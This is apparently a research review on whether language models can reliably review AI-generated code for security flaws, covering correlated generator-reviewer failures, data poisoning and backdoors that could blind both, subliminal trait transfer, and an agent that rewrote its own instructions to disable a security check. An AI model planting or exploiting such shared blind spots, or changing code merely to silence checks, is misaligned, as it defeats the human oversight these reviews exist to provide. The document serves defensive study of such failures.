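A reviewer can also work while the generator is still writing. SecCodePRM, which Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) present in *SecCodePRM*, gives a security score to each new block of code in light of everything before it. It is a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, changed so that it produces two probabilities instead of text. A blank line usually marks the end of a block, and the block's score is

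*r* = P(secure) − P(vulnerable)

which runs from −1 to 1. To judge the whole program, SecCodePRM takes a weighted average of the block scores:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ, where *wᵢ* is proportional to exp(−*rᵢ* / τ)

Blocks with low scores get more weight, and the number τ controls how much more. Suppose three blocks score 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. Their ordinary average is 0.33, which looks safe, but with τ = 1 the weighted average is −0.14 because the one dangerous block outweighs the two harmless ones.

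The training data comes mainly from pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. If the fix changed part of a block, the old version of that block gets the label "vulnerable", and every block in the fixed version gets the label "secure". Fix commits that also change unrelated code cause errors in these labels.

The researchers compared SecCodePRM with seven general open models on unfinished code. The models read the earlier code and said whether the current block was vulnerable:

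| Benchmark | SecCodePRM, F1 | Best general model, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SVEN | 50.2% | 25.5% |
| PrimeVul | 55.7% | 21.4% |
| ReposVul | 23.8% | 0.5% |
| PreciseBugs | 90.0% | 16.9% |

On SVEN, the best general model, GPT-oss-120B, caught only 16% of the vulnerable blocks, and 71% of its warnings were correct. SecCodePRM caught 56%, and 45% of its warnings were correct. The comparison favours SecCodePRM because it had trained on other parts of the same collections, with labels made in the same way, while the general models had only a prompt.

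SecCodePRM's result on complete functions is hard to believe. It reportedly judged 93.7% of the PrimeVul pairs correctly, with no false alarms. Phoenix got only 64.4%, even though it received information from the fix, and some PrimeVul labels are wrong or contradict one another. On SVEN, whose labels were checked more carefully, SecCodePRM's accuracy was 72%. Its high PrimeVul score is probably due to overlap between the training data and the test, because several of the training collections draw on the same public fixes.

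All four benchmarks consist mainly of code from existing projects. The evidence on generated code comes from a different experiment. A generator wrote 20 candidate programs for each task in the CWEval benchmark, a scoring model picked one, and tests checked whether it worked and was secure. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, 42.9% of the programs SecCodePRM picked met both conditions, compared with 38.7% for a reward model without security training and 32.7% for selection based on the generator's own probabilities. With a 30-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 54.6%, 47.9% and 41.6%.

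The percentages are consistent with a set of 119 tasks, so SecCodePRM's lead over the other reward model is five tasks in one case and eight in the other. Using a scoring model to choose seems to help, but the extra benefit of security training is uncertain.

### Review followed by repair

*Securing AI-Generated Code* tested whether four Claude models could recognise and remove security flaws in their own code, using 26 Python tasks. Each model wrote a program, reviewed it and rewrote it using the findings and some background on the types of weakness. CodeQL and Bandit scanned the code before and after the rewrite.

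The average number of scanner findings per program fell 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. The reduction ranged from 9% for Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts, to 54% for Sonnet 5. When the models also received the initial scanner findings, the average reduction was 57%.

Depending on the model and setup, 15% to 22% of the rewrites added at least one new finding, so the 42% is a net figure. With review alone, the rewrites removed roughly 63% of the original findings but added about 0.28 new ones per program, so more than a third of the findings left at the end were new. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) report in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* that new weaknesses often come from code added to check or clean input.

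The 57% is less convincing than the 42%, because the models corrected their code using the same scanners that were later used to grade it. Nobody tested whether the rewritten programs still worked, so deleting a feature would count as a successful repair if it removed the warning.

Lunghi and colleagues avoided both problems by testing function and security separately from the scanners. They had each model criticise and revise its own program until it found nothing more to correct, for up to five rounds. Besides RiskyPy and SecEvalPlus, they used BaxBench, which attacks running web applications. The table shows the share of programs that were both working and secure, without and with self-review:

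| Model | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5% → 63.5% | 31.4% → 31.2% | 38.9% → 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7% → 25.6% | 12.9% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5% → 31.5% | 9.3% → 10.0% | 4.8% → 6.0% |

Only the strongest model benefited from self-review, and only on RiskyPy, where the share of its programs that the judge considered insecure fell from 45.7% to 27.4%. On SecEvalPlus, exactly a third of its programs passed the security tests with or without self-review. Scanners also do better on RiskyPy, where they detect many of the flaws, than on SecEvalPlus, where they miss nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-72B did worse on RiskyPy after self-review because its revisions broke many programs, reducing the share that worked from 82.6% to 58.0%.

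False alarms do more damage when they are sent back to the model that wrote the code than when they are reported to a developer, because the model may change sound code to satisfy them. The BaxBench tasks require each application to accept connections from outside, but a Semgrep rule warns against this. When Lunghi and colleagues passed on the warning, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Models reviewing code also defer to scanners. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they became more likely to judge code safe when a scanner wrongly indicated that it was.

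Optimising code to pass a scanner can also give a false impression of progress. On RiskyPy, scanner-guided methods increased the share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, the gain in working and secure programs was significant in only two.

One of those two gains came from a method that runs Semgrep after every line the model writes. If a warning appears, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reached 64.4% on RiskyPy this way, about the same as with self-review. It produced 1.7 times as many tokens as without any review, compared with 18.3 times as many for self-review.

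More rounds of revision don't necessarily make code more secure. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed ten programs through ten rounds of revision with four kinds of prompt. Vulnerabilities often persisted or increased, even when the prompt asked for better security. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites an increase of 37.6% after five rounds, apparently from the same experiment, but ten starting programs are too few for a reliable rate.

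GPT-4o had also criticised and improved its own code in each of the 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari's team labelled, but 39% were still vulnerable. Programs were secure in 64% of cases when GPT-4o named particular lines or weaknesses in its criticism, and in 56% when it gave only general advice such as "use secure functions". In one example, a program was supposed to redirect visitors only to a permitted website, but its check was incomplete. GPT-4o repeatedly presented the program as secure, and neither scanner flagged it. Once the researchers mentioned the type of risk, GPT-4o found and fixed the remaining flaws.

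### From CriticGPT to current products

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes an early model reviewer, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. To create examples with known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, into ChatGPT's answers and described them as if they had just found them. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported more problems that did not exist. People who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did alone.

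Companies now offer language-model security reviewers as products, and researchers have begun to test them independently. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight current models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine major systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol caught the most.

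Among the products built around the models, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often gave no finding, while Anthropic's Defending Code system raised recall by 7.7 points at a higher cost. The recall figures don't show whether Codex Security also raises fewer false alarms. The code changes tested come from the history of large, established projects, so the results are limited as evidence about model-written code, as are those on old C functions.

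## How often generator and reviewer fail on the same code

How much flawed code gets through depends on both the reviewer's miss rate (21% in self-review) and how often the generator and the reviewer fail on the same tasks.

### The joint failure rate

Suppose that on task *x* the generator writes a flaw with probability *g*(*x*), and that the reviewer misses the flaw with probability *r*(*x*). The chance that the code for this task is flawed and gets through is *g*(*x*) · *r*(*x*). Averaged over all tasks, this gives

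average of *g* · *r* = (average of *g*) · (average of *r*) + covariance of *g* and *r*

The covariance is positive when tasks that are harder than average for the generator also tend to be harder than average for the reviewer. It is zero when the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative when tasks that are harder for the generator tend to be easier for the reviewer. A positive covariance can come from tasks that are hard for all models, from similar training, or from planted examples in both models' training data.

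In this invented example, a tenth of the tasks are hard for both models:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | *g* | *r* | Flawed and cleared, share of all code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1% |
| All | 100% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 9.0% |

The generator and the reviewer each fail on 18% of tasks on average. Multiplying these averages predicts that 3.2% of the code will be flawed and still pass review. The true figure is 9%, and the covariance between their failures accounts for the 5.8-point difference.

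The generator writes flawed code in 18% of cases, and the reviewer approves half of that flawed code, a miss rate of 50%. On a benchmark with one flawed program for each task, the reviewer's miss rate would be only 18%. That figure would be correct for the benchmark but would badly understate how often the reviewer misses this generator's flaws.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote picks the output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

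*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them on a million more and compared their results with those of a reference program.

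Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson point out that they tested only one fairly small problem, and that voting may still help, though less than it would if the programs failed independently.

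Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers never influenced one another. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably hard and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance between the programs' failures can even be negative.

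The same mathematics applies to looking for faults, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed. In the example above, half of the flawed code comes from easy tasks and half from hard ones, and the reviewer misses 50% of it. If independent failures were the rule, a second review by the same model would lower that to 25%. In fact it lowers it only to 41%:

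½ · 0.1² + ½ · 0.9² = 0.41

Now suppose the second review comes from a different model, one that misses flaws in the easy tasks with probability 0.9 and in the hard tasks with probability 0.1. This model also misses 50% of the flaws when it works alone. Together, however, the two models miss only 9%:

½ · 0.1 · 0.9 + ½ · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09

Littlewood and colleagues thought complementary strengths were a more realistic hope in finding faults than in writing programs. Measurements are needed to determine whether two language models have such strengths.

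### The same problem, given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

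Most of the failures came from one misconception. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

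Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for 56% of all failures. About a third of the trios still failed, on roughly 416 inputs on average, evidently because two of their programs shared the same misconception.

Ron and colleagues tested agents only on writing code, but a reviewer with the same wrong idea about circles would probably approve the faulty programs. Generators must also have security flaws on some of the same tasks. In Veracode's October test, models failed on average 87.4% of the log injection tasks. Two models that each fail at that rate must both fail on at least 74.8% of the tasks.

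### Shared errors on questions with known answers

The largest measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

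Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller one. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore removes only a small part of the shared error, at least on this kind of test.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

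These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The covariance in the joint-failure formula depends on whether the models are wrong on the same questions, so none of the percentages can be plugged directly into the formula. Also, a reviewer that misses a flaw can be wrong in only one way, by clearing the code.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that comes closer. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, are both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions. Only agreement beyond that level indicates similarity:

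similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities each model gives to the options. They too found, using the refined measure, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

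### Leniency towards similar models

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

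Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise its own style or favour its maker. A reviewer that considers queries built by joining strings normal would approve them whoever wrote them.

Favouritism in the narrower sense is harder to establish, since a judge may rate its own answers higher simply because they are better (*Beyond the Surface*, 2025). Its ratings have to be compared with an independent measure of quality, which tests can provide for code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines a bias coefficient as the share of programs that the judge calls correct minus the share that pass the tests. If a model approves seven of its own ten programs and only five pass, the coefficient is +0.2.

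That measure would suit a security team poorly because opposite errors cancel out. A judge that wrongly approves three programs and wrongly rejects three others gets a coefficient of zero. A more useful measure would compare a reviewer's miss rate and false alarm rate on its own code with those on other models' code. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for security flaws. Blain and Noiseux asked each model only about its own programs, and Morkonda and colleagues did not check the code that GPT-4o had cleared.

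### A second reviewer from another company

The closest available experiment covers errors of all kinds. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. Ten were pieces of code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were scripts for talks. Opus 4.6 also planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Several models then reviewed the documents, among them Opus 4.6 itself in a new session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the results of the first round, in which both models saw only the document and not the request behind it:

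| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 found | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Opus 4.6 missed | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Two reviewers can find quite different errors and still miss the same ones more often than chance would predict. Of the 85 errors that at least one of the two models found, 50 turned up in only one model's review. Yet both models missed 65 errors, compared with the roughly 54 (94 · 86 / 150) expected if their misses had been independent.

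One review each by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64. The counts varied between rounds, but the mixed pairs always found more errors (67 to 85) than the pairs of Opus reviews (45 to 64). This may be partly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. In the 29 documents where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as a mixed pair (76 against 82). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, had no clear advantage over Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

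Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the code than GPT-5.4, with an F1 of 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% when it also had the original request and 29.8% when it did not. With the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors than Opus 4.6 (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its warnings were correct (36% against 47%). By a rough keyword count, 136 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms were about features or tools that the reviewers described as nonexistent.

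Opus 4.6 shows no sign here of reviewing its own code more leniently. But it had planted these errors deliberately, and a model might well recognise such errors while missing the ones it makes unknowingly, which determine the covariance between generator and reviewer. The scoring is also rough, because a program matched the findings to Korean descriptions of the errors. Since 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first round were in English, the program may have undercounted what Opus found.

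In HoF-Bench, which does test security flaws, using different models worked only slightly better than repeating one.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri offer a possible explanation for such a benefit. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a flaw that GPT-5.5 caught in a pull request, it had often identified the relevant code but treated a plausible safeguard nearby, such as a permission check on a similar function, as sufficient without checking that it applied. When reviewing whole repositories, Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught the unsafe library call that GPT-5.5 missed.

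### Why findings rarely overlap

Two industry studies from 2026 seem to contradict the evidence on shared errors. In one, the security company Echo gave three open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false alarms and documented behaviour. Of these issues, 100 (83%) were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

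It is tempting to conclude that each model has its own special strengths. Low recall would produce the same pattern. Suppose the projects contain 288 issues, and each model finds any given issue with a probability of one in six, independently of the others:

| Found by | Echo's count | Expected |
|---|---:|---:|
| One model | 100 | 100 |
| Two models | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 1.3 |
| None | unknown | 167 |

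The numbers 288 and one in six were chosen to fit Echo's result, so the match doesn't prove that the models behave this way, and Mythos in fact found more issues than the others. Still, three interchangeable models with poor recall could produce the same result. In that case, they would have missed more issues than they found. If some issues are hard for every model, they would have missed even more.

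Some of the disagreement concerned what counts as a vulnerability. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Testing showed that its severity was low. Other findings may also have been inaccurate. Echo sent 55 findings rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed that 31 were highly severe.

The second study comes from Contrast Security, a company that monitors running applications. It ran three AI scanners on the same code, and they agreed on 5% of the findings (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). But when Contrast ran a single scanner three times, the scanner reproduced only 17% of its own findings. Most of the disagreement would therefore have occurred even with one tool.

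Echo has published no comparison of repeat runs by the same model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a small test in which Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same change and each reported problems that the other did not. It notes that without a repeat run of each model, nobody can tell how many of the differences came from the models and how many from chance.

False alarms lower the overlap further, because two reviewers are far more likely to report different nonexistent problems in the same code than the same one. False alarms may also be expensive to sort out. Contrast's figures put the cost of scanning a codebase of two million lines at about $315, and the cost of sorting through the findings at about $128,000.

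Low overlap is still a good reason to combine reviewers or run one several times, provided someone can check the results. Echo warns that an attacker using one model may find a flaw that a defender using another has missed. That is right, but results vary so much between runs that the attacker could also find the flaw using the same model as the defender.

### Several reviewers and the flaws they all miss

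In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He concedes that a model family may have the same blind spots when it writes and reviews code, and proposes that several different agents must agree before a change is merged.

False alarms add up if any single reviewer can block a change, as they do with repeated runs of one model. Correlation reduces this problem, because reviewers that flag the same sound code block less of it in total. A majority vote would let through most of Echo's 121 issues, because only one model found them.

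Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than adding models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while a check with independent sources approved 22.9%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) offers a reason that fits code review. A reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether it is consistent but not whether it does what its owner intended, because it has nothing to compare the code with. For the invoice function in the first section, a written rule about who may see an invoice would probably help more than a second model reviewing without that rule.

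Counts of overlapping findings leave out the flaws that every reviewer missed, but tests with known flaws reveal them. Dahiya and colleagues found vulnerable samples that all their models missed, including their security-specialised model, and sound samples that every model flagged. All ten models tested on HoF-Bench also missed some of its flaws. That benchmark contains only flaws that an AI system had already found, so the share that all models miss could well be higher in ordinary code.

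## Poisoned training data that reaches both generator and reviewer

If an attacker planted examples in the training data of both the generator and the reviewer, the resulting shared failures would be more dangerous than those caused by hard tasks, because the attacker would choose where both models fail. In the joint-failure formula, the planted examples would add tasks on which *g* and *r* are both close to 1.

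### What must be true for the reviewer to fail too

Suppose a poisoned generator writes the string-joined customer search from the first section whenever a trigger appears. The reviewer shares this planted weakness only if three conditions hold:

1. The planted behaviour has reached the reviewer.
2. The reviewer's input contains the trigger, if the behaviour needs one.
3. The behaviour changes the reviewer's verdicts, not just the code it would write.

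The trigger may be in a file that the generator had open, while the reviewer receives only the finished function. Giving the reviewer the whole repository has the disadvantage of making it more likely to encounter the trigger.

The third condition is the least certain. The examples planted to poison a generator are pieces of insecure code, and training on them makes the model more likely to write similar code in similar contexts. A reviewer predicts a verdict, "vulnerable" or "sound", and the planted code contains no verdicts. The unpoisoned models that Blain and Noiseux tested flagged most of the proven flaws in their own code, so a model can write a flaw and still flag it in review. But a model trained on many examples of an insecure pattern may also come to treat it as normal, and an attacker could add false verdicts to the training data.

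### The same weights

If one model both writes and reviews the code, the planted behaviour has certainly reached the reviewer. The other two conditions may still fail.

Asking a poisoned model whether someone has poisoned it is not a useful check. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, poisoned two models, one of which learned to write vulnerable code after a trigger phrase. Neither model could name its trigger when asked. Extra training on reversed examples, which lead from the behaviour back to the trigger, barely helped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best of 200 guesses scored 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other. Only a further stage of training that rewarded guesses that set off the behaviour taught models to name their triggers reliably.

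Reviewing code is easier than naming a trigger, because the reviewer only has to notice that the query is unsafe. Shen and colleagues' test of self-knowledge did not measure whether models can notice this.

### The same base model

A company may fine-tune one base model twice, once to write code and once to review it. Behaviour planted in the base model can then affect both versions only if it survives both rounds of fine-tuning.

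In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) poisoned two older code models, PLBART and CodeT5, during pre-training, then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. The planted behaviour still appeared both when the models looked for defects and when they wrote code.

One poisoned base model can therefore damage both a generator and a reviewer. However, the researchers controlled the entire pre-training, which gave them far more influence than an outsider who plants a few files would have. They also used separate training methods to plant behaviour for classifying code and for generating it, so their result doesn't show that behaviour planted only in code generation would spread to reviews.

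### The same public code

Models from different companies have different weights, but they may learn from the same public repositories. Planted files can cause a shared failure only if both companies collect them, the files pass both companies' filters, and the resulting behaviour survives all later training.

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration that poisoned training data can compromise code generators. The researchers added a few specially written files to the training data of code-completion models, including one based on GPT-2. The models then suggested insecure code in contexts the researchers had chosen. The attack could also target a single repository or developer, and the existing defences the researchers tested were largely ineffective.

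Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the much larger datasets used to train larger models dilute the effect of planted files. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

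The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models.

A small set of public files could therefore affect several companies' models at once. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team didn't test whether it survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. It remains unknown how many documents it would take to teach a large model to write a plausible vulnerability, or to approve one in review.

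Models trained on the same data can also share a weakness that no attacker planted. Chen, Sun and colleagues (*Securing Code Understanding*, 2026) searched normally trained code models for harmless-looking features that change a model's output. Features found using two models also worked, though usually less well, on a third model with a different architecture but the same fine-tuning data. The features transferred better between models with the same data than between models that shared only an architecture. These transfer tests covered code search and code summaries, not security review.

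### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. If those outputs contain planted insecure code, they are another source of poisoned data. More surprisingly, a trait could pass from teacher to student through outputs that show no sign of it.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

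*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a modified method to pass preferences between different model families, so this limit does not apply to all planted behaviour.

Nief and colleagues also found that the original effect was fragile. It disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. The dispute is not settled. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) cites a reply that, judging by its title, claims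 the effect occurs with adapters of every size, given enough data and the right learning rate.

A preference for wolves is always present, whereas a poisoned generator may misbehave only after a trigger. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested triggered behaviour directly. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger. The students never trained on the poisoned examples. Some learned from text that the teacher had written, either lists of numbers or answers to ordinary requests. Others learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The table shows how often each student refused requests containing the trigger that transferred best:

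| Student | Before training | Text: numbers | Text: ordinary answers | Probabilities: numbers | Probabilities: ordinary answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Triggered refusal hardly passed from teacher to student through written text, but it often passed through the teacher's full output probabilities. Usually only someone who runs the teacher can see these, so this route matters most within one company or when the teacher is an open model.

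Knowledge of benchmark questions passed more easily from teacher to student. Teachers trained on a set of science questions raised their students' scores by 3.2 points on average through lists of numbers alone, although in a control test a teacher without that training also produced some gain. A general habit, such as treating queries built by joining strings as normal, might therefore pass from generator to reviewer more easily than a triggered one, though Mansurov and colleagues did not test code.

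### Planted blind spots in reviewers

Researchers have also poisoned reviewers directly. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested two known attacks on three small defect detectors, and the planted triggers produced the intended verdict nearly every time. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) describes such an attack, in which a detector labels defective code as defect-free when a trigger is present. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a planted blind spot in the security reviews of an 80-billion-parameter coding model.

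A poisoned model can also mislead a reviewer indirectly, through the summaries of code changes that some products give to the person or model checking the code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that attacks on code-summarising models still worked when less than 0.01% of the training samples were poisoned.

These experiments show that a blind spot can be planted in a reviewer, but the researchers trained the models specifically to fail at the task they then tested. The results don't show that a reviewer acquires a blind spot from examples meant for a generator.

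### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a generator and then tested a reviewer of the same origin, so the shared blind spot is an inference from the separate links above.

The closest work is Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studied coding agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and tools. The agents practised on page-fetching tasks whose tests only insecure code could pass. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, then gave itself instructions that often led it to switch off a security check unnecessarily in new page-fetching tasks. The contamination often persisted after further practice on clean tasks. One of the agents had an internal review committee, which did not stop the contamination. But the underlying models were never poisoned, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when both generator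 and reviewer are trained on poisoned data.

A direct test could work as follows:

1. Train two generators that differ only in whether their data contains the planted examples.
2. From each, derive one reviewer for every route: the generator itself, another model fine-tuned from the same base, a model trained separately on the same code, and a model trained on the generator's outputs.
3. Give every reviewer the same vulnerable and fixed functions, each with and without the trigger.
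4. Compare recall and false alarm rates.

The poisoning's effect is the drop in recall that the trigger causes in a reviewer from the poisoned line, minus the drop it causes in the reviewer's clean twin. If the trigger lowers recall from 80% to 50% in the poisoned line and from 80% to 78% in the clean line, the shared blind spot accounts for 28 percentage points. The fixed functions are needed to show whether the trigger hides flaws or makes the reviewer flag less code of every kind.

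Because the researchers would know the trigger, about 300 vulnerable functions with it and 300 without it would usually be enough to detect a drop in recall from 80% to 70%.

### Why average accuracy does not reveal a rare trigger

A company that buys a reviewer doesn't know the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 snippets. The chance that *n* random snippets all lack it is 0.999*ⁿ*. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, this must fall to 5%:

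0.999*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

Most of the tests described so far are much smaller. The current PrimeVul pairs include 435 vulnerable functions, and a set of that size would have only a 35% chance of containing such a trigger.

Meeting the trigger once is also not the same as noticing it. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of ordinary vulnerable snippets and none of those with the trigger. Its average recall is

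0.999 · 80% + 0.001 · 0% = 79.92%

In a test with 3,000 vulnerable snippets, chance alone can easily move the measured recall by more than a point in either direction, which would hide a loss of 0.08 points. The reviewer would miss about 600 snippets for ordinary reasons and about three because of the trigger. Even if it caught all 3,000, there could still be a rarer trigger, or one that occurs only in a particular company's code, as in the targeted attacks by Schuster and colleagues.

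### A reviewer of different origin

A reviewer with different weights and a different base model avoids the two most direct routes for poisoned data, but it may still have learned from the same public code or from the generator's outputs. A model's company name isn't a reliable guide to its origin. Mansurov and colleagues note that DeepSeek used training data from its R1 model to make smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, which come from other companies.

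Some evidence suggests that a reviewer with a different origin from the generator can find planted flaws. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which checks a generator before anyone relies on it. For each type of flaw, CodeScan gives the generator the beginnings of 20 harmless programs, tries many possible next tokens, and looks for code structures that keep recurring. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the recurring code contains the flaw. CodeScan does not need the trigger, because a poisoned generator tends to finish the planted code once it has that code's first token.

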